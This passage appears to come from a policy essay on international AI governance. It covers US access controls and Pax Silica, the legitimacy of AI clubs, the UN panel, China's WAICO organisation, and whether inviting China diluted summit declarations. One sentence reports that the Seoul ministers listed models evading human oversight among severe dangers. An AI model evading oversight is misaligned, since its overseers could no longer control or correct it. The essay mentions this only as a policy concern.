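|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable benefits, no alternative | 0 | 0 | 14 | Yes |
| One-in-five risk of losing access | 0.2 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Modest alternative | 0 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| Both | 0.2 | 2 | 10.4 | No |

The country in this example would join if it faced either problem alone, but it stays out because it faces both. A good alternative would probably also reduce the penalty P, in which case the calculation overstates the country's incentive to join.

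The events of June 2026 must have raised most governments' estimates of r. After the controls ended, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to an Axios report republished as Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). At the American government's request, OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June to partners the government had vetted. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so partners can't look up the conditions under which access might be restricted again.

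Governments nevertheless kept joining. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands all signed the Pax Silica declaration in the last full week of June, while the order was still in force. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions better coordination among trusted allies and new opportunities for European business. Signing probably required so little of these governments that even unreliable benefits were worth having, though it may instead be that the order did little damage to the American offer. A Commission spokesman said within days that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer that stands to gain from doubts about American reliability, told Axios that governments were joining Pax Silica and working with American technology where they could, while building around the rest. A club that asked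 its members to adopt demanding safety rules would learn much more about how far they trusted it.

The alternative to American AI has also improved. Chinese open-weight models rivalled the best American systems by August 2026 and cost less, The Straits Times reports, and the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot in July made investors doubt how long the American lead would last. These models also appeal to governments worried about losing access, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. China, which has proposed an international organisation of its own, can also offer partners technology without asking them to follow American rules.

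American specialists expected the June order to help China. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, says that much of the world would probably now prefer Chinese open-weight models, "at least on the margin". Emily Weinstein, another former Commerce official, compared the situation to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications, because China often supplies the infrastructure as well as the model, free or at a much lower price. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes a similar prediction about foreign sales.

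These are forecasts, and there is some evidence against them. Anthropic pointed out in May that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed American ones, and that Chinese laboratories seemed to be withholding more of their best models. Kimi K3 came out two months later, so the second observation may already be out of date.

Chips are probably a stronger incentive than access to models. A country that downloads a Chinese model still needs computers to run it, and an estimate cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at only 4% of Nvidia's. With that output, China can equip some favoured partners but not the whole world. But companies may also get around chip controls. In July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining advanced Nvidia chips illegally. If he is right, Moonshot built one of the most attractive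 alternatives partly with hardware that the controls were supposed to deny it.

The American government also wants to sell AI technology as widely as possible, which is hard to combine with running a club. A country that can buy American technology on ordinary terms has less reason to accept a club's rules to get it. In September 2026 Kratsios said that the United States wanted to make its chips, models and applications available to all its "partners, friends, and allies all around the world", according to Gulf News' *US sees India as 'extraordinary' AI partner, says Howard Lutnick*. Amodei's essay criticises this treatment of AI as an export industry.

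Members could make the benefits more dependable by agreeing in advance when a supplier may cut the others off. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, asked for something like this after the June order. He told Axios that trusted partners should take part in decisions about controls, so that they all apply similar standards instead of having a decision imposed on them. Some partners have the leverage to press for such an agreement. The United States needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced chips, for example, and the Netherlands could offer tighter controls on ASML's sales to China in return for secure access to models. Washington would then risk losing those controls if it cut off Dutch access.

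## Legitimacy and the response of countries left out

Many governments outside the clubs resent rules that a few rich countries wrote without them, and secure access to chips and models would not resolve that complaint. Some of these governments have joined a new organisation led by China. How much weight their complaint deserves depends on what gives an international body the right to make rules.

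### Participation and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the distinction between input and output legitimacy, most fully in *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union. People may accept a decision because they, or someone who answers to them, helped make it (input), or because it solves a problem they could not have solved alone (output).

A club can achieve its aims while excluding many of the countries it affects. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. Many had no part in writing them, and comply partly because the task force publishes lists of places with weak controls, which discourages banks from doing business there. Someone who mainly wants less money laundering will probably call this a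 success, but a finance minister in a small country on the list may see it as rich countries giving orders.

The talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have the opposite problem. More than 120 states are parties to the convention, including the United States, China and Russia, so no major military power can complain that the others left it out. But decisions need consensus. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and still had no treaty on them by the end of 2025.

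Scharpf also argued that a minority accepts being outvoted only if it trusts the majority to consider its interests. He thought this trust required a strong shared identity, whereas legitimacy based on results required only a common interest. Rivals have little shared identity, so a major power would see little authority in a majority vote it lost in a large AI body. This helps the case for clubs, since friendly countries could start voting much sooner. But voting would make a club's decisions legitimate only for its own members, so a club that wants the whole world to follow its rules needs another argument for why outsiders should.

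### Whether the consent of undemocratic governments counts

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed a test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They considered the consent of states too weak a standard on its own, and global democracy out of reach for now. Their test requires the continuing consent of democratic states, and adds three standards:

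- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something that people could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would clearly do better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct broadly matches its stated aims and procedures.

It should also publish enough information for outsiders, such as campaign groups, to check its work and argue with its aims.

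Democracies have a special place in this test of legitimacy because a government that does not answer to its people cannot consent on their behalf. This is the main democratic argument against judging a summit's legitimacy by how many countries attend. China's attendance may improve a summit's results because its government controls a large part of the world's AI industry, but it does not bring the consent of China's 1.4 billion citizens, who could not choose the delegate and cannot vote him out.

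The argument is sound within limits, but it justifies the existing clubs less than their supporters might hope. The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. If democratic consent is what matters, a host should worry about leaving out India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa before it worries about leaving out China. Excluding an authoritarian government also gives its people no more say than they had before.

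Buchanan and Keohane distinguish having the right to rule from being believed to have it. A club of democracies might meet their standard for the right to rule, and most governments might still ignore it because it didn't consult them. A host who needs those governments to act has to care whether they consider the club legitimate, however they came to power.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

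The best-known measure of participation comes from a United Nations advisory body of 39 AI experts, which Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined which of the UN's 193 members had taken part in seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118 in none.

| Initiative counted | Year | Did China take part? |
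|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | No |
| G20 AI principles | 2019 | Yes |
| Ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI | 2022 | No |
| Drafting of the Council of Europe convention | 2022–24 | No |
| G7 ministers' statement | 2023 | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 2024 | No |

The count of seven countries partly reflects which initiatives were included. One is a statement by the G7, so no more than seven countries could have taken part in all of the initiatives. Without that statement, the count rises to nine, because Australia and Turkey took part in the other six initiatives.

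The figure of 118 countries is the more serious one, and most of those countries are poor or small. But the advisory body's count left out regional efforts such as the African Union's strategy, as well as the UN's own texts, including UNESCO's near-universal recommendation on AI ethics. Participation can also mean very little. China, for example, counts as a participant in the G20 principles, which it accepted without helping to draft the OECD text behind them.

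Since 2024, more countries have endorsed international texts on AI, but participation in drafting them has spread less widely. The advisory body's count of 118 countries in none of the listed initiatives leaves 75 that had taken part in at least one. Even if all 75 were among the 90 signatories of the New Delhi Declaration, about 15 signatories must have come from the 118, so adding the declaration to the list would cut that number to roughly 103 at most. The Hiroshima Process has also gained supporters outside the G7, including Laos and Cambodia, which were both among the 118.

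### The UN's panel and Dialogue

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* describes how the universal alternative to like-minded clubs developed at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-led resolution on trustworthy AI and a China-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. That September the members agreed on a Global Digital Compact, and in August 2025 they created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

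The panel has forty experts, proposed by the Secretary-General and appointed by the General Assembly, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the first forty in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Only four come from the two countries that release most of the notable models, two from the United States and two from China. This makes the panel more representative of the world, but its members may know less about what happens inside the leading laboratories. Still, good scientists work in many countries, and the panel can consult others.

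Each year the panel is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its mandate requires it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It has no right to inspect a company, test an unreleased model or demand data.

The Dialogue is the political half. Every UN member can attend, and companies, researchers and campaign groups can take part alongside them. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarize the meetings, and their summaries feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, but participants do not negotiate rules. Neither body covers military AI.

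The UN does better on participation than any of the seven initiatives in the advisory body's count, though its "universal" membership covers only member states and so leaves out Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. It has little to offer a government that wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous. Supporters can reasonably answer that a shared account of the science has to come before shared rules, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also began by writing summaries. But much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists could measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies.

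### Building a rival institution

A country that dislikes an existing institution can try to change it, ignore it, turn to another one, or found a new one. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane studied the last two responses in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). In regime shifting, a dissatisfied coalition moves an issue to another existing body. In competitive regime creation, it builds a new body to challenge the old one. In both cases, the alternative body's rules or practices must conflict with the established ones or change them significantly.

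Renewable energy is one of their examples. The International Energy Agency admits only OECD members, and some governments thought it focused too much on fossil fuels and nuclear power. Germany led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, with membership open to all UN members. Germany already belonged to the older agency, so it was not reacting to exclusion. The two agencies have since worked together.

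Guey and colleagues, who mapped fifteen AI bodies and texts, apply the idea to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. They also consider two gentler readings. WAICO might complement the UN, which China describes as the main place for making global rules, or it might help developing countries form common positions before going to larger forums. They think the last reading, "a caucus with an address", fits best.

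### From proposal to signing ceremony

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with a 13-point action plan. He warned an audience that included many delegates from developing countries that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The offer included training, research partnerships and open-source models.

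Xi Jinping promoted the idea that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea. In June 2026 the Chinese government said it was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Russia sent a deputy head of its presidential office and Pakistan its deputy prime minister, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

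Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Several did so through their ambassadors in Beijing, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37. (SESEC is a project through which European standards bodies follow developments in China.)

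| Region in SESEC's list | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
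| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 12 August Wang Yi was referring to 38 founders. SESEC cites a Chinese research centre's estimate that the 37 founders have nearly half of the world's population. Based on ordinary population figures, the share is closer to 40%, and China accounts for more than two fifths of those people.

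Guterres attended the ceremony. At the conference the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the governance initiative that Xi had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His praise was useful to Beijing, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026).

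Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November. The Russian site Klerk.ru (2026) gives the same date for the agreement itself, though this may be a mix-up of the two. Members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

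### How WAICO makes decisions

In June 2026 Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutional structure, the joint lowest score among their fifteen cases. The scale gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, decision rules and a defined membership. The agreement signed in July provides for all five, so on paper WAICO would now match the EU AI Act, which has the top score, though it still has to find leaders and funding.

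Anna Sytnik, a member of an expert council on Russia and BRICS, examines the agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority", 2026), an article for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote in the agreement's council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, that means 26 votes, so China has no formal veto and could be outvoted.

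Sytnik doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the treaty documents. The agreement asks members to consider regional balance when they choose a chair and staff the secretariat, but it doesn't require rotation. WAICO intends to help coordinate rules and technical standards, but it has no permanent, independent scientific body. It can accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. Sytnik found no limit on how much one donor may give, no public register of donations and no procedure for conflicts of interest.

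These gaps matter for Buchanan and Keohane's test. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa hold competitive elections, so WAICO has the consent of some democracies. But outsiders would struggle to check whether the organisation follows its stated aims if they cannot find out who pays for it. The G7 is not very open either, since it negotiates its texts in private, though the OECD publishes the companies' reports in full.

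### Three expectations

A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues set out three expectations that, if met, would support their view of WAICO as the anchor of a second pole in AI governance, one focused on development. We can check these expectations against the list of members and the agreement.

The prediction that members will mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies is correct. The International Monetary Fund classes none of the 37 members on SESEC's list as an advanced economy, and no member of the G7 or the EU has joined. Of the 37, 28 had taken part in none of the UN advisory body's seven initiatives. The nine exceptions are Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa.

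The prediction was fairly safe, though. Guey and colleagues mention that reports on the regional spread of the countries China had invited were already circulating when they wrote.

The founding agreement is open to all states and sets no political or values test. It refers to the UN Charter, national sovereignty and, according to SESEC's summary, "civilizational diversity", but few governments would have trouble accepting any of these. The founders include one-party states, monarchies and elected governments. No country that regularly criticises China has asked to join, so it is unclear whether the council would welcome one.

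**WAICO will have little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI.** Three of the 37 WAICO signatories (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) also belong to the partnership, which had 44 member countries when it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. A random draw of 37 of the UN's 193 countries would include about eight of those members. Serbia is hard to fit into any theory of separate camps, because it hosted the partnership's summit in December 2024 and signed the WAICO agreement nineteen months later.

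All three expectations hold, but that doesn't prove two poles are forming. Rich allies of the United States had security reasons to stay away from a Chinese-led body whatever its entry rules, and poorer countries had practical reasons to join one that offered training. Both groups would have behaved the same way even if nobody had thought of WAICO as a pole.

Many WAICO members have also stayed in other groups. Kenya belongs to the international network of government testing bodies, which excludes China. Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam support the G7's Hiroshima Process. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica group in June 2026 and WAICO in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries could lose their place in Pax Silica if they also join the Chinese system, but it had not adopted this as a rule when she wrote.

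China's usual partners do not all back WAICO either. By Sytnik's count, seven of the eleven BRICS members signed the agreement, but India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia did not. The declaration from the September 2026 BRICS summit in Delhi welcomes the Shanghai conference but does not mention WAICO, which was founded just before it. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation.

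For the same reason, WAICO only partly meets Morse and Keohane's definition. It has a dissatisfied coalition and a new institution, but so far few rules that conflict with anyone else's. A member can follow the Hiroshima code without breaking any promise made in Shanghai. Conflict is most likely over technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising standards among WAICO's main functions. If WAICO's members bought Chinese systems built to one standard while the G7 countries used another, companies would have to choose between them or pay to meet both. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority, and standards seem the most plausible way for it to do so.

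### Whether exclusion caused it

One explanation for WAICO is that the democracies provoked it by excluding China. The OECD, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI all made their rules without China, which then founded its own organisation and kept it open to other countries. Chinese leaders encourage this reading when they contrast WAICO with monopolies and closed groups.

The dates fit poorly with the claim that China created WAICO because it was left out of other forums. Xi announced his governance initiative, from which WAICO grew, in October 2023, after China had accepted Britain's invitation to Bletchley. By the time Li proposed the organisation in July 2025, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration and led a successful UN resolution on AI. When the 29 founders met in Shanghai a year later, China also had two experts on the UN panel and a right to attend the UN Dialogue. Brazil,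 Indonesia and Kenya also signed at Bletchley and later joined WAICO.

China has also built rivals to institutions it already belonged to. It was a member of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund when it launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. Its complaint was that it had too little influence, as the US Congress had held up a reform that would have given China more votes in the Fund. SESEC sees WAICO as a product of years of effort to build an alternative system of governance, and as the counterpart of a World Data Organization in Beijing.

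Exclusion from technology may have mattered more than exclusion from meetings. The United States tightened its chip controls the day before Xi announced his initiative. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times read as a rebuke of American policy. At WAICO's first summit, an Iranian official similarly criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures". Attending a British or French summit would not have addressed either complaint.

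China would probably have built something like WAICO even if it had been in the OECD's drafting group in 2019. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody can observe what China would have done in that case, and taking part might have led it to see more use in the existing bodies.

Exclusion explains why the other founders joined the organisation better than it explains why China created it. Of the first 37 members, 28 had taken part in none of the seven initiatives in the UN's count. But 90 of the 118 countries in that position did not sign, so being left out was clearly not enough to make a country join. China was also offering practical help. Sytnik lists 5,000 training places for developing countries, centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. A government with few AI specialists could receive this help and accept almost no obligations in return.

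The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank suggests that many other things affect which countries join. Britain, France, Germany and Italy became founding members of the bank despite American objections, but none of them joined WAICO. All four were already helping to make AI rules elsewhere, and their relations with China had become much worse since they joined the bank.

India may be the most important country still undecided about joining WAICO. It wants to speak for developing countries itself and hosted the New Delhi summit partly for that purpose. Sytnik thinks India could join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions, and expects the question to come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

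## Whether an invitation strengthens a rival's approach

Three of WAICO's founders, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, had attended the Bletchley summit alongside China. Critics of inclusive meetings worry that these meetings help China win support for its view of how governments should treat AI. They accuse the host of lending standing, that is, making a state's approach to AI more acceptable to others by inviting that state or signing texts with it.

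The critics object to two features of China's approach. The state controls what AI systems tell people, and national sovereignty takes priority over individual rights, so other governments have no business complaining about censorship. Their argument has four steps:

1. An invitation gives the rival status.
2. That status makes its approach more acceptable to third countries.
3. Hosts weaken shared texts so that the rival will sign them.
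4. These costs are greater than the benefits of having the rival there.

Weaker texts would be a cost even if an invitation gave China no status at all, so each step needs its own evidence.

### Precedents from the internet and telecommunications

Air Street Press, the publication of a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, made the objection most bluntly. Before the summit, it argued that democracies had little to gain from inviting "a hostile government with a track record of subverting international institutions".

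The essay starts with China's rules at home. China's 2022 regulation on deepfakes refers to "correct political direction", and its rules on generative AI require content to reflect socialist values. Some Western commentators like individual provisions on privacy or liability, but Air Street thinks nobody can separate these from the political purpose. It expects a government with that purpose to push international rules the same way, and gives several precedents:

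- China still violates many of the promises to open its markets that it made on joining the World Trade Organization in 2001.
- It has tried to move internet standards away from bodies that include companies and engineers, and into the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency where only governments can negotiate.
- It used Huawei to promote a new internet protocol, New IP, that would let network operators read what people send, identify the sender and block delivery.
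- In ITU study groups, it told company delegates to obstruct work on matters such as 5G until others accepted Chinese proposals. It also made delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted.
- It set up the World Internet Conference to promote "cyber sovereignty", its model of state control over the internet. At the first one, someone slipped a draft communiqué under delegates' hotel doors after midnight, with changes due by eight in the morning.

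All of this comes from Air Street, which invests in AI companies and may have reasons to dislike global regulation whoever writes it. If the account is right, it is a good reason to be careful in technical bodies, where the wording of a standard can determine how equipment works, but it is less relevant to a summit that issues a non-binding declaration. China was already a member of the ITU, like nearly every other state, so no host could have kept it out. Air Street also writes that many of these efforts failed because democracies rallied to block them, which they could do because they belonged to the same bodies. The midnight communiqué does support the critics, because it suggests that Beijing cares about getting foreigners to endorse its texts.

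### What Beijing made of the invitation

Chinese state media treated the invitation as a sign of status. The day before the summit opened, Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who said the meeting might lose all its significance if China stayed away.

But the same article was scornful of the summit. Another Chinese expert, Qin An, complained that "like-minded" countries were following America in excluding China and forming a "small circle". Shen thought China could hold a more influential summit itself. To show China's importance, Global Times cited a brokerage's estimate that the country had about 40% of the world's large language models. The paper therefore based its case for China's status mainly on Chinese industry, and used the invitation as confirmation. If Britain had not invited China,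 the paper could have put more emphasis on the "small circle" complaint instead.

China also had its own text to promote, the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi had announced it two weeks earlier at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) covers much the same ground as Western documents on safety. It calls for testing based on levels of risk and for AI that always remains under human control.

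The differences are political. The Initiative calls on suppliers of AI to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It opposes both using AI to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order" and forming "exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It supports making AI technologies available on open-source terms and holding discussions at the United Nations on a new institution to govern AI. It lists "democracy" among humanity's common values but never uses the phrase "human rights".

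At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui used his speech to promote the Initiative. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, quotes him calling for cooperation to share AI knowledge and make the technology public "on open source terms", almost exactly as the Initiative does. Britain therefore gave China a platform, but it is unclear how much this helped. China had released the Initiative before the meeting, which shows that it could reach a large audience without British help. But Britain had confirmed the invitation a month before that release, so we can't tell from the dates whether Beijing would have written the Initiative without Bletchley.

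### Whether third countries were persuaded

The invitation spread China's approach only if some third country found that approach more acceptable because Britain had treated China as a partner. Air Street wrote too early to offer an example. It pointed to East African governments that received Chinese money and expertise for copying China's censorship, but that influence came through aid, which doesn't depend on who attends a summit in England.

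China could also promote the Initiative outside the summit. On 23 October, its ambassador to the UN sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). In the week of the Bletchley summit, a senior official at China's internet regulator proposed using the Initiative to guide the development of technical standards, according to SESEC. Either step could have mattered more than a speech at Bletchley, especially the standards proposal if Chinese equipment built to those standards sells well abroad.

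Membership of WAICO provides a crude test. Three of the 27 countries that attended Bletchley with China (11%) were among WAICO's first 37 members, compared with 33 of the 165 UN members that did not attend (20%). Attending the summit with China evidently didn't lead many countries to join its organisation. But many of the Bletchley guests were American allies that would have stayed out of WAICO anyway, and governments that weren't at the summit could still have noticed China's invitation. Joining WAICO is also very different from adopting Chinese censorship. A better test would track changes in countries' laws on AI and online speech, and check whether officials cited China's standing abroad when making those changes.

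### Rights and sovereignty in the shared texts

It is easier to check whether China's presence diluted the texts, because they are public. If it did, the texts China signed should contain less about human rights and democracy, and more about sovereignty, than comparable texts it did not sign.

The current version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions freedom of expression, human rights and democratic values. The G7's Hiroshima texts also refer to human rights and democratic values.

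The Seoul summit of May 2024 is the most useful comparison because it produced two texts a day apart. Ten countries and the EU, the same governments that had joined the closed testing session at Bletchley, issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024).

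China signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), agreed in Paris. It also signed the Bletchley text, published by the UK Government, and the 2026 New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Text | China signed? | Human rights | Democracy | Sovereignty or national differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
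| OECD recommendation, as revised in 2024 | No | "human rights" | "democratic and human-centred values" | None |
| G7 Hiroshima texts, 2023 | No | Included | "our shared democratic values" | Each jurisdiction applies the code in its own way |
| China's Initiative, 2023 | Its own text | "rights and interests of humanity" | "democracy, and freedom" | "national sovereignty" |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | "human rights and fundamental freedoms" | None | "national circumstances" |
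| Seoul leaders, 2024 | No | "human rights, fundamental freedoms and privacy" | "democratic values" | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | No | "human rights and fundamental freedoms" | None | "different domestic capacities" |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes | "human rights based" | None | Countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | None | Only as wider access to AI | "respecting national sovereignty" |

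China signed the declarations at both Bletchley and Paris, and both refer to human rights. Its own Initiative, issued two weeks before Bletchley, had left that phrase out. The Bletchley declaration also doesn't mention exclusive groups or national sovereignty. It does let each government classify risks according to "national circumstances", which a critic could object to, but the G7 allowed its members similar freedom in a code that China had no part in.

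The phrase "democratic values" disappeared from the texts with more signatories, but China can't be the whole explanation. All ten countries behind the Seoul leaders' text accepted a ministerial statement without the phrase a day later, when 17 more countries joined them. These included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two monarchies with their own reasons to avoid it. The comparison is imperfect because China attended the ministers' meetings, and the drafters may have hoped it would sign. Still, a host who wants to keep the phrase would probably have to leave out several partners as well as China.

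The New Delhi declaration is closest to what the critics fear, because it refers to national sovereignty but not to human rights. But the host was a democracy, and TIME reported that China was "all but absent" from the summit. India may have chosen wording that Beijing would sign, or it may have preferred that wording itself. It may also have had the United States in mind, whose endorsement Brookings considered noteworthy after the country gave none in Paris. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) criticises the summits for advancing "soft governance instruments" in which governments and industry deepen their alliances, a complaint that doesn't depend on China. The missing reference to human rights is weak evidence about China's influence, because it has several possible explanations.

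Both sides support development. The Initiative calls for help for developing countries, the OECD's first principle includes sustainable development, and the Seoul leaders wanted to narrow digital divides between countries. China did not introduce the subject at Bletchley, where many of the other guests were developing countries with a direct interest in it.

The G20's adoption of the OECD principles in 2019 is also evidence against dilution. The Japan Times (2019) reported beforehand that attention was on whether ministers could agree, but China and Russia accepted the OECD's wording on human rights and democratic values. The G20 (2019) headed the relevant principle "human-centered values and fairness", which was also the OECD's heading at the time. The OECD's current heading, "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", sounds stronger, but it dates from 2024, when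 the OECD expanded some of its headings.

If China did weaken a text, the evidence may be easier to find in the detail on safety than in the language on rights. The Seoul ministers named specific dangers, such as models that help people make chemical or biological weapons or that evade human oversight, and planned to identify thresholds for severe risk. The Bletchley declaration has nothing as precise, and China didn't join the Seoul ministers' statement. But Seoul came six months later and built on Bletchley, so some added detail was likely anyway.

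These comparisons cover only the wording of non-binding documents. Leaving "democratic values" out of a declaration does not take away anyone's rights, and China's acceptance of "human rights" at Bletchley did not lead it to relax its censorship.

### Western influence on China

*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) describes outside influence on China, whereas the objection assumes that ideas mostly spread from China to other countries. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley's role and that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China since the summit. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent the loss of human control over AI. In 2024 the Communist Party linked AI safety to national security in its plan for the economy and society.

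The timing suggests a link, but Chinese officials had other reasons to worry about AI by 2024, including the models' rapid progress. Singer also accepts that China's rules on AI-generated content are incompatible with Britain's commitment to free expression.

Stronger evidence comes from companies. At Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made voluntary safety commitments. The organisers had approached Chinese companies, but only one, Zhipu, signed. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two documents.

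In both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, companies promise to attack their own models to find severe dangers, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to organise themselves to keep advanced systems secure. Some of the wording is identical, so Singer had good reason to think that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the Chinese commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work. That alliance's earlier proposals formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the commitments could come to have real effect.

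However, the Chinese document omits the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, in which Western companies promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and decide what they would do if a model crossed them. It does more than the Seoul commitments on data security and open-source models. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen fixed limits as too restrictive while it was trying to use AI to revive the economy.

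Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar practice. DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments, yet one of its models did very badly when the American government tested it with malicious requests. Nor does the borrowing prove that invitations work, because anyone could read the Seoul commitments online. A like-minded club that published a good code might influence Chinese companies in the same way without inviting anyone from China.

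*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two countries more broadly. It uses 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other sources. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each side told its domestic audience. Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or form of governance they concerned. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled their own disagreements by discussion.

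| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Transparency to users, reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
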